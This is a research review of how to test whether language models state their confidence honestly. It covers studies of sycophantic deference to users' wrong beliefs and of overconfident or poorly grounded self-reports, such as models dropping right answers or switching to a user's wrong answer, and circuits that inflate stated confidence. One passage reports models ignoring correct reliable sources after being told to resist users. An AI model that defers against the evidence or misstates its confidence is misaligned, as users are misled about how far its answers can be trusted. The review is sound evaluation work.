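A test of honesty has to rely mainly on stated confidence, because that is what the model tells the user. Confidence measured by repeated sampling helps to interpret a steady result. If stated confidence stays at 95% while sampled confidence swings between 40% and 90%, by more than repeated runs of one wording would explain, then the model's confidence depends on wording in a way the stated figure doesn't show. With 200 questions and five wordings, taking 16 samples of each version requires 16,000 requests instead of 1,000. A tester who can't make that many requests could sample a random tenth of the questions, plus any question where stated confidence moved sharply.

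## Checking whether the shift is deference to the user

A model is sycophantic if it gives a user's view more weight than the evidence for it warrants. A neutral rewording contains no view to defer to, so sycophancy is an unlikely cause when confidence moves between "In which year did the Suez Canal open?" and "The Suez Canal opened in what year?" It is a plausible cause when the wording hints at what the user thinks, as real questions often do. A tester can look for it by adding such hints and comparing the shifts in confidence. Since the user's view is also evidence, a shift towards it isn't a fault in itself.

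Most studies of sycophancy record whether a model changes its answer, not how its confidence changes. If a model kept the answer 1869 but its confidence fell from 95% to 55%, those studies would record no effect.

### Direction of the shift

A deferential model shifts its confidence towards the user's opinion, while another model might lose confidence after any extra sentence, even one that supports its answer. To tell them apart, the tester needs to include user opinions for and against the same answer in separate prompts and record the model's confidence in that answer each time, as in this invented example.

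| Sentence added to the question | Model A's confidence in 1869 | Model B's confidence in 1869 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| "I think it was 1869" | 90% | 65% |
| "I think it was 1859" | 60% | 65% |

The pull towards the user is half the gap between the model's confidence after one opinion and its confidence after the opposite one. It is 15 points for model A and zero for model B. Model B's confidence falls after "I think it was 1859", but it falls just as far after the opposite opinion, so the fall is not evidence of deference. Model A does move towards the user, but this may be justified. A fall from 80% to 60% is correct if the user is 2.7 times likelier to name 1859 when it is the right date than when it isn't.

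Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, ran this comparison on 14 open models and 42,608 factual questions. They worded the user's opinion in 21 ways, using each wording once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and recorded when the models changed their answers. The table shows their results averaged over models and topics.

| Change of answer | User names the right answer | User names a wrong answer |
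|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 4.5% | 19.5% |
| Wrong answers that became right | 52.8% | 9.6% |

Most, but not all, of the shift is towards the user's opinion. In 4.5% of cases, a model changed a right answer after the user had endorsed it. Sampling noise can't explain this, because the models used greedy decoding and repeated runs gave identical output. The extra text must have changed the answer for some reason other than deference. If that happens equally often when the user is wrong, only about 15 of the 19.5 points are a response to the user's opinion.

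The wording with the largest effect is a doubtful case of sycophancy. When X was wrong, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" cut average accuracy from 0.57 to 0.28. The next strongest wording, which attributed the answer to an expert, cut it by 0.16. In the first prompt, the user tells the model what "we" think, so X is a correct reply to the literal question. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task.

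They also measured token-level confidence as the average log-probability of the response's tokens. They graded each question's difficulty by how many of three reference models could answer it.

| Difficulty | Change in confidence, right opinion | Change in confidence, wrong opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | +0.076 | +0.062 |
| Hard | +0.061 | +0.038 |
| Easy | +0.034 | +0.015 |
| Easiest | −0.008 | −0.003 |

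These changes are small, since a rise of 0.062 multiplies the typical token probability by about 1.06. They don't show that the models became more confident in their original answers, because Seo and colleagues didn't hold the answer fixed. A model may also give an answer a higher probability because it is already in the prompt. To check the direction of the shift properly, the tester would measure the probability of "1869" after both opinions.

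A second study varied how strongly the user commits to a view. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added opposite suggestions to 500 prompts from each of three sets: moral disputes, comparisons of two responses, and debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter. The suggestions came in three strengths, from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". Six models replied with a single token, so the study measured answers and not confidence. The score compares how often a model takes a position when nudged towards it and when nudged away:

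S = log₁₀(share of "yes" after a nudge to yes / share of "yes" after a nudge to no)

If a model said yes to 80% of questions after one nudge and 40% after the other, S would be log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of zero means no pull in either direction. On the moral disputes, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which corresponds to taking the suggested side 3.3 times as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or 1.3 times as often. Scores generally rose with the strength of the user's commitment.

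Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the user's view on the debate questions. After the strongest suggestions its score was −0.35, so it said yes less than half as often when the user was certain of yes as when the user was certain of no. This is still a failure to judge the question on its merits, but a tester who only counted changed answers would have mistaken it for deference.

The logarithm makes extreme scores hard to interpret. Bhalla and Gligorić add 0.000001 to both shares to avoid dividing by zero, and Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition. With 500 prompts, a score that high is possible only if the model never took the position when nudged away from it. A single exception would have lowered the score to about 2.7. For confidence, the plain difference in points or log-odds is safer.

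A model may also agree with a suggestion because it tends to say yes. To control for this, *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with the suggestion built into the question, in both plain and negated forms. For example, "Is this a consumer question?" and "This is not a consumer question, correct?" name the same category but need opposite answers. Models with good average accuracy almost never got every version of a question right. The study measured only answers, but the same control works for confidence. A tester can ask how likely it is that the canal opened in 1859, and separately how likely it is that it didn't.

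### Right answers that become uncertain

A user's mistaken belief can also make a model less sure of a right answer without making it adopt the wrong one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, using 12,165 yes-or-no questions taken from Chinese search queries. Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The "Uncertain" option is a coarse statement of confidence, though the study used no confidence score.

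When the user stated a wrong belief, DeepSeek with reasoning turned off changed 18.4% of its right answers to uncertain ones and another 12.1% to wrong ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may answer "Uncertain" to soften disagreement, as people do to avoid embarrassing someone. If so, its stated confidence would understate its actual confidence, which would matter for a test of honesty.

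The totals for right and wrong beliefs make that reading less convincing for DeepSeek.

| Model | User's belief | Right | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | None stated | 51.5% | 21.0% | 27.5% |
| | Wrong | 47.4% | 22.1% | 30.5% |
| | Right | 48.1% | 22.6% | 29.3% |
| Qwen, reasoning | None stated | 61.3% | 29.3% | 9.5% |
| | Wrong | 56.1% | 41.4% | 2.5% |
| | Right | 71.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |

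DeepSeek became slightly less accurate and more uncertain even when the user was right, so its behaviour resembles that of model B in the invented example. Many of its answers also moved away from the user's belief. DeepSeek lost 30.5% of its right answers after hearing a wrong belief, yet its overall share of right answers fell by only four points. About a quarter of the answers that weren't right before must therefore have become right, even though the user had argued for the wrong side. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but Liu and colleagues repeated only a sample of the prompts that contained a belief and none of the baseline prompts, so we don't know how much.

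Qwen with reasoning behaved like model A. Its accuracy rose ten points when the user stated a right belief and fell five when the user stated a wrong one, and it answered "Uncertain" less often in both cases. In five of the six combinations of model and reasoning setting, "Uncertain" became rarer whether the user was right or wrong. Reasoning made right answers less likely to become uncertain in all three models, but it also made uncertain answers more likely to change to the user's wrong answer. With reasoning on, 56.1% of Qwen's uncertain answers changed this way.

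### The same claim from someone else

If a model's stated confidence shifts just as far when a stranger makes the claim, the shift isn't specifically deference to the user. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used this control in *BASIL* and, unusually, measured stated probabilities. They asked models how likely it was that a conversation would end in a certain way, that an action was moral, or that a behaviour was acceptable in some culture. Each question came with a piece of evidence. In one version nobody gave an opinion, in another someone with a common first name believed in the outcome, and in the third the user did.

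They measured each shift as a change in log-odds:

shift = log(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − log(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

The last column of the table converts the extra shift for the user into percentages, taking the logarithms as natural ones.

| Model | From no opinion to a third party's | From the third party's to the user's | What the user's opinion adds to a confidence of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | Rises to 93% |
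| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | Rises to 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | Rises to 85% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | Rises to 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | Rises to 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Rises to 81% |

The user's opinion had a statistically significant extra effect on all six models, but for the two commercial ones the effect was about one percentage point. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift appeared when anyone held the opinion, not just the user. The small Llama models shifted only when the user held it.

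The comparison between the third party and the user is well controlled, because the only change is from a name to "I". The comparison with no opinion is less well controlled, because that prompt presented the evidence as true ("suppose we know"), while the other versions gave it only as somebody's reason for a belief. A model might reasonably give the evidence less weight in that form, which would hide some of the third party's influence and could explain the figures just below zero.

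Atwell and colleagues then asked whether the shifts made the models less rational. They had each model state the probability of the outcome X before the evidence E, and the probability of the evidence if X happened and if it didn't. Bayes' rule gives the confidence the model should have after the evidence:

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

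For example, a model might give two negotiators a 50% chance of a deal and estimate that both are willing to compromise in 60% of talks that succeed and 30% of talks that fail. Learning that both are willing should raise its confidence in a deal to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or 67%. If it instead said 60%, then 65% after the user predicted a deal, the user's opinion would have moved it closer to the rational figure. Atwell and colleagues often found this kind of shift, which they describe as being right for the wrong reason.

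The benchmark is less useful for detecting sycophancy than the log-odds comparison because it is computed from the evidence alone, so it would mark a model as wrong for sensibly taking a knowledgeable user into account. The models were also inconsistent before anyone gave an opinion, typically about 30 points from their own benchmark. Atwell and colleagues report, as one of their main results, that deference increased the error when the model was already above the benchmark and the user pushed it higher, but this is true by arithmetic.

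Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) extended the comparison to sources more credible than the user in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on MMLU-Pro questions that the models had answered correctly. They added one sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option and counted how often a model switched to it. They measured only answers for these four models.

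Experts, textbooks and lookup tools moved the models far more often than the user's own belief did. When the researchers gave a source a record of being right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, models followed it more as the record improved. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's option. But the user had more influence than an unnamed acquaintance, as Atwell and colleagues also found.

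Shapira and colleagues also measured token-level confidence in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded how much the log-odds of a wrong option rose after someone endorsed it.

| Model | Endorsed by the user | Endorsed by a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 6.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.37 | 24.97 |

We can compare these shifts with what the evidence warrants. On a four-option question, a source that is right 90% of the time names a given option with probability 0.9 if that option is correct and about 0.033 if it isn't. The ratio is 27, which justifies a log-odds shift of 3.3. A claim from a user who is right half the time justifies a shift of only 1.1. Llama shifted by 5.59 after the user's claim, enough to raise an option from 1% to 73%, so the user had far too much influence on it. By this standard, the reliable source did too, unless the model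 treated it as equivalent to two independent experts. Llama also barely distinguished between the two speakers.

### Uncertainty before the user speaks

People are more open to correction when they are unsure, and they should be. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models yield only when they are unsure. They asked seven models each multiple-choice question 100 times at temperature 1 (50 times for GPT-5.4) and computed the entropy of the answers, which is zero if they are all the same.

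In the main test, a model chose from four options, including the correct one. The researchers then offered a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between that option and its first answer. The table gives the share of questions on which the model switched. The study used sampled confidence to measure the model's initial uncertainty but didn't measure confidence after the challenge.

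| Questions | GPT-5.4, samples all agreed | GPT-5.4, samples differed | Seven-model average, all agreed | Seven-model average, differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models switch answers more often when they are uncertain at the start. The largest gap was in economics, where Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the questions where its samples agreed and 77.2% of the others. Seo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared questions by difficulty. In geography, a wrong opinion overturned 43% of right answers to the hardest questions and 11% of those to the easiest. A tester who compares two models' deference without accounting for their initial uncertainty may therefore just be measuring which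 model the questions were harder for.

Guo and colleagues describe a model as absolutely certain when its samples all agree, and any switch it then makes as "pure sycophancy", but neither inference is reliable.

Agreement among samples doesn't rule out uncertainty. A model with a 2% chance of answering differently on each try would still give 50 identical answers 36% of the time. More importantly, unanimous answers can still be wrong. Gemma 3 27B gave unanimous answers to roughly 90% of questions in some of these sets. If only 60% of a model's unanimous answers are right, reconsidering them after an objection is reasonable. A tester can check the accuracy of the unanimous answers before calling them certain.

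Another problem is that a model may switch to the new option because it believed that answer all along and wasn't originally offered it. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and the tester offers 1869, 1871, 1879 and 1889. The model may pick 1869 every time because it is the nearest date. If the tester then adds 1859, the model will switch to it. With ten original options, there is a one-in-nine chance that a randomly chosen wrong option is the one a mistaken model prefers. If a model preferred a wrong option on half the questions, this alone could cause switches on up to 6% of all questions, which is about GPT-5.4's rate on economics. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-5.4 switched more often when the researchers chose a new option that it found plausible.

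Finally, the standard challenge asked the model to "consider this alternative option" and re-evaluate the question, without saying that anyone endorsed the option. The model therefore had no stated opinion to defer to, although it might infer from the request that its answer was wrong. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues compared this wording with "I believe the correct answer is" the new option, and with a report that a physician or a panel of economists had suggested it. Switching generally increased with the apparent authority of the source. The difference in switch rates between the neutral and "I believe" wordings is a better estimate of deference than the switch rate alone, because both rates include any effect of the new option itself.

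### Approval-seeking or misweighted evidence

There are two main accounts of why models defer too much to users. On the approval-seeking account, training on human ratings has taught them to agree with users because raters prefer agreement. On the other account, which Shapira and colleagues defend, models treat claims in the prompt as evidence and give unsupported ones too much weight. The difference matters for a test of honesty because an approval-seeking model may misstate its confidence, while a model that misweighs evidence may accurately report confidence that the evidence doesn't justify.

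Shapira and colleagues tried to determine whether the shift was deference to the user by changing who would see the answer. They told the model either that the user would read its reply and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the four frontier models by about the same amount in both cases. To check that models understood and used the information about who would see the reply, the researchers also included a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would see it.

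This is evidence against a model that works out, case by case, how to please its reader. It is weaker evidence against a habit of seeking approval, because a model whose training rewarded agreement could keep agreeing even when there is no one to please. Both versions of the prompt also stated that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have reduced any effort to please the user in both cases.

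Wishes test deference more directly, because "I really want the answer to be 1859" is no evidence about the canal. In the two small open models, wishes changed answers at least as often as beliefs did. On two of the test sets, the rates were 57.7% for wishes and 57.4% for beliefs in Llama-3.1-8B, and 73.6% and 51.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison is rough because each rate pools several wordings, but a model weighing evidence should hardly have responded to wishes. An instruction to consider whether the user's claims were correct cut Llama's rate to 4.3% for wishes but only to 21.8% for beliefs, so the two effects are at least partly separate.

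| Observation | Approval-seeking | Misweighted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Credible sources moved models more than users did | Doesn't explain it | Explains it |
| Users moved models more than strangers did | Explains it | Explains it only if models take users to be better informed |
| Hiding the answer from the user changed little | Explains it only as a habit | Explains it |
| Wishes moved small models as much as beliefs | Explains it | Doesn't explain it |
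| Models yielded more when they were unsure | Explains it only if agreeing is easier when unsure | Explains it |
| Adding "I will be evaluating your response" to an opinion mattered little | Doesn't explain it | Explains it |
| Adding "I am an expert in this area" to an opinion mattered little | Makes no clear prediction | Explains it only if models distrust such claims |

The last two rows come from Seo and colleagues, who found that average accuracy varied by at most 0.02 between wordings that gave the user more or less authority or expertise.

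A further experiment suggests that the two accounts may describe a single mechanism. Shapira and colleagues searched the billions of weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for those that most supported yielding to users, and set 1,000 of them to zero. Llama then yielded to users on 37.5% of questions instead of 57.4%, with little change in its general abilities. But the effect of a reliable source giving the right answer also fell, from 6.14 to 2.86 in log-odds. When they searched again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same as in the first search. When they searched using ordinary factual recall, only about 1% were the same.

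The same change cut Qwen's response to wishes from 73.6% to 36.0%, so these weights affect more than responses to evidence or beliefs. They seem to support a cruder tendency to move towards whichever option the prompt favours. That would explain most of the table, at least for small models. The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on the frontier models, whose weights aren't public, and they didn't report the test with wishes for them either.

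### Resisting users and accepting good evidence

If a model uses the same mechanism to follow users and reliable sources, making it resist one may make it resist the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this on a balanced set of questions. In half of them, the model's first answer was right and someone endorsed a wrong one. In the other half, its first answer was wrong and someone endorsed the right one. The figures are the share of cases in which the model adopted the endorsed answer.

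| Model | Suggested by the user | Suggested by a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 ignored reliable sources about three times in four, including when they were right. It would look much better on a test that only challenged models with users' mistakes. Sonnet 5 accepted too much from users, but it distinguished more between users and reliable sources, with a gap of 20 points compared with 6 for Opus 5.

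Opus 5 may just have been surer of its answers, which would make it resist challenges from any source. Shapira and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Sampling each question first, as Guo and colleagues did, would let researchers compare the two models on questions where they were equally sure. But the trade-off also appeared within single models, where differences in knowledge can't explain it. Telling models to resist users, without mentioning other sources, also made them less willing to follow those sources. Across the frontier models, the reductions in deference to users and to other sources had a correlation of 0.87.

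Liu and colleagues found a similar drawback. When they told Qwen with reasoning not to accommodate the user, its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 63.3% where the user was wrong and fell from 71.0% to 64.4% where the user was right, so the user's answer had almost stopped affecting its accuracy. The gain and loss nearly cancel in an experiment where the user is wrong exactly half the time, but a person who volunteers an answer is probably right more often than that, so the instruction would probably lower accuracy overall. With reasoning off and the user wrong, the same kind of instruction raised Doubao's share of uncertain answers from 36.3% to 50.0% and lowered its share of right answers.

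The trade-off may be avoidable. Bhalla and Gligorić used ten worked examples to have models work out what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought the models' scores close to zero in most cases, and the researchers report that it didn't make models less responsive to genuine evidence. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned away from users' suggestions, leaned further away.

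To score confidence fairly, a tester can state how reliable each speaker is and calculate how confident the model should be after hearing from them. Suppose a model is 80% confident that the answer is 1869, and 1859 is the only other possibility. If a source that is right 90% of the time says 1859, the model's confidence in 1869 should fall to 31%. If a user who is right 60% of the time says 1859 instead, it should fall only to 73%. A model that stays at 80% both times is ignoring the evidence, and one that drops to 31% both times is giving the user's claim too much weight.

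## Checking whether the model knows its own uncertainty

If a model's confidence moves between two neutral wordings by more than the noise floor, three explanations remain. In terms of the Suez Canal example, they are:

- **No settled uncertainty.** The two wordings lead the model to different internal estimates. The stated 90% and 65% may each be an accurate report of the estimate at that moment.
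- **Poor access.** The model's internal state contains a steady signal, say 80%, but the process that writes the number doesn't use it.
- **Distorted report.** The number does depend on the steady signal, but some wordings push it up and others push it down.

More than one can be true of the same model, for instance on different questions. They predict different results:

| | No settled uncertainty | Poor access | Distorted report |
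|---|---|---|---|
| Internal measures when the question changes wording | Move | Hold still | Hold still |
| Stated confidence within one wording | May predict correctness | Predicts it worse than internal measures do | Predicts it if the internal signal does |
| Order of answers by stated confidence, across wordings | Changes | Changes, or all the numbers are alike | Stays much the same |
| Decisions to abstain | Move with the stated number | Hold still and ignore the stated number | Hold still and follow the order of the stated numbers |

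A change in a model's stated number doesn't by itself show whether the report is false or the model's internal state has changed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two other commercial models an impossible task and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7. The ratings fell by an average of 1.17 after the models used a tool described as resetting their internal state, though the task stayed impossible. Szeider notes that the ratings could be false or could accurately report a state that the tool's description had changed. To tell which, a tester needs a second measure, taken from the model's behaviour or its internal workings.

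### A signal that affects behaviour

The best evidence that models have a usable confidence signal comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They studied when GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B abstain, meaning decline to answer. The experiment used 1,000 factual questions with four options each and had four phases:

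1. The models answered every question, with no option to abstain. The researchers recorded token-level confidence, rescaled to fit accuracy on other questions. In a separate request, they had the model choose one of ten phrases to describe its confidence.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no right answer. In fact they all had one.
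3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal state to raise or lower its confidence and counted how often it abstained.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. Its token-level confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. Ten more points of confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely, and confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or subject matter. GPT-4o couldn't abstain in the first phase, so that confidence can't be a by-product of deciding whether to abstain.

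However, GPT-4o's choice of which questions to answer was only loosely related to its confidence. Its token-level confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If it had kept its original answers and given only the 43% it was most confident in, at least 81% of those would have been right. Instead, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question. The warning about unanswerable questions may have led it to abstain for reasons other than low confidence.

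For the third phase, the researchers averaged Gemma's internal state over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference shouldn't reflect accuracy. They then steered Gemma on 500 new questions by adding this difference to its internal state or subtracting it. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

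This large effect may not be due to confidence alone. The researchers defined "high confidence" as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to abstain. The difference they added may therefore partly represent a bias for or against abstaining, which would change how often Gemma abstained even if it did not represent its own confidence. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to probability moving from abstaining to the real answers, but that movement is almost identical to the decision itself. The link between the first two phases is better evidence that the signal is confidence.

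In the fourth phase, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. A neutral rewording can therefore determine whether a model acts on its confidence, possibly without changing that confidence.

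Stated and token-level confidence each helped predict abstention in all four models, although the correlation between them was only 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, a linear probe of the internal state just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-level confidence. Once the researchers had accounted for that internal state, knowing one measure barely improved predictions of the other. Both measures seem to capture part of the same richer state, so Gemma, at least, seems to have partial access to its own uncertainty.

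Even if Gemma had perfect access to its internal state, its confidence wouldn't be very accurate, because that state predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues also didn't reword the questions, so they didn't test whether the state changes with the wording.

### When the model forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model works out its confidence only when asked. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, Gemma's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence phrase. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

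Steering the state at the line break changed the confidence that Gemma later stated, while steering one token later had no effect. The researchers also replaced the internal representation of the answer with an average, and Gemma's stated confidence fell to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original state at the line break partly reversed the drop. Copying the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered Gemma's stated confidence, even though the question and answer hadn't changed. Gemma therefore seems to compute its confidence right after answering and retrieve it when asked.

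This helps a tester who rewords only the confidence request and puts it after the answer. The new wording can't have changed the state at the line break, so if the stated confidence changes by more than noise, the change happened during retrieval or reporting. This reasoning doesn't apply if the request comes before the answer or if the question changes. The inference is also uncertain because restoring the line-break state recovered only part of the confidence. Gemma may evaluate its answer further after reading the request, and a new wording could affect that.

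### Distortion in the report

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push stated confidence too high. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The search had four steps:

1. Measure the model's preference for high numbers, as the average score it gives to six numbers from 70 to 99 minus the average for six numbers from 0 to 30.
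2. Take a question the model got wrong, and make a copy of the conversation in which the correct answer replaces the model's own.
3. Keep the cases in which this replacement sharply lowers the preference for high numbers.
4. Estimate how much each connection inside the model contributes to the drop, by multiplying the change in its signal by the effect of that signal on the preference.

The connections with the largest contributions form a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. The top 3,000 connections made up less than 0.6% of the total, but removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Largely the same components appeared in the results for all three question sets.

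The researchers then subtracted the overconfident signal from the circuit's top ten components while the models rated their confidence. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) before the subtraction and at the best subtraction strength.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-3B before | Qwen2.5-3B after | Llama-3.2-3B before | Llama-3.2-3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.570 | 0.020 |
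| NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.074 |

These results show that the circuit raises stated confidence, but not that stated confidence is much more informative without it. Llama's Brier score on PopQA was 0.161 at the setting with the lowest ECE. A model that was right 20% of the time and stated 20% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

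To see whether the circuit depended on the wording of the request, Zhao and colleagues repeated the search with three other wordings, using Qwen on PopQA.

| Request | Drop in preference for high numbers | Top-ten components shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | 10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | 3.75 | 7 |
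| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | 3.35 | 6 |

Qwen2.5-3B has 612 components of this kind, so two random lists of ten would share 0.16 on average. Sharing six to eight means that largely the same components produce the stated confidence under every wording. But the size of the drop varied threefold, as we would expect inside the model if its reports were distorted. These results come from one small model on one question set, and the drop is in raw scores, so we can't convert it into percentage points.

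The circuit also responds little to whether an answer is right. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect" instead of "politician". Across such cases, replacing the model's answer with the right one lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.50, while replacing it with another plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.71. The circuit seems to favour whatever answer the model itself gave. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) similarly reports that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from near zero when presented as the user's to as high as 60% when presented as the model's.

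The response format can distort a model's stated confidence even more than the wording can. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words, in 27% when it could abstain and in 80% when it gave a number. A tester who asked only for numbers might conclude that this model can't recognise its own uncertainty, although the model usually expressed that uncertainty when it used words.

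### Reports that barely depend on the answer

A model's stated confidence should change when its answer changes. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested whether it does in Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question and, after each answer, computed the probability the model gave to each possible confidence rating. They compared these probabilities for every pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Most divergences were close to zero. Other measurements suggested that the models relied much less on the answer than on the question when producing the rating.

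The researchers counted any divergence up to 0.1 as near zero, which is generous. If the probability of the top rating fell from 95% to 65% and one other rating had the remaining probability both times, the divergence would be only about 0.08 using natural logarithms. Some of the sampled answers may also have meant the same thing, and so should have received equal confidence. The stronger evidence is that the divergences were concentrated near zero and that the models' stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance.

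The finding seems to conflict with the way Gemma 3 27B appears to use its answer to form its confidence. The models are different, and the larger one had an AUROC of 0.71, so it may be better at this. But a model could also evaluate its answer and then state a confidence that reflects too little of that evaluation.

Models may also accept several incompatible answers when they know little about a topic. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. In their example, a model that has never heard of Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and 60% to 1990, because seeing a claim in the prompt makes it seem more likely. They had Qwen3-8B generate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, measured P(True) for each answer separately, and added the results, discounting answers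 that overlapped in meaning. The totals should be no more than about 1, but they were often higher, especially on questions the model got wrong, which had a higher mean and median total than those it got right.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that the model has a coherent underlying confidence, and that suggestibility inflates it by about the same factor for every rival answer. Dividing by the total did improve calibration, as that assumption predicts. But the model may have no single underlying confidence, because the answer Qwen favored often depended on whether it was generating answers or judging them. The answer it was most likely to generate was also the one it rated most likely to be true on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

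There is also some evidence that models have poor access to their own uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that linear probes of internal states had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. The internal states therefore contained information that was missing from the stated confidence. But researchers train such probes on answers marked right or wrong, so a probe may find a pattern that the model never uses as a sign of uncertainty.

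### Hedging words and self-descriptions

A model's hedging words could be informative even if it uses them differently from people. If one model always used "perhaps" when it was 85% confident, a tester could learn to read it that way. Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such model-specific meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they averaged the model's sampled confidence over the sentences that contained it.

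These averages predicted confidence fairly well within one question set but less well on others. GPT-5's sampled confidence differed from the average for the hedge it used by 11 points on new questions from the same set, and by 26 points on questions from a different set. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across question sets, but mainly because sentences with no hedge ranked highest. Without those sentences, the rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So hedges don't have fixed meanings even within a single model. However, Liu and Cohan didn't test paraphrases, and moving to a new question set is a much bigger change than a neutral rewording.

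A model's self-report can be perfectly stable and still contain no information specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer on a given subject if a user objected. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and the model's measured behaviour.

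| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| The average of what other models predicted for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

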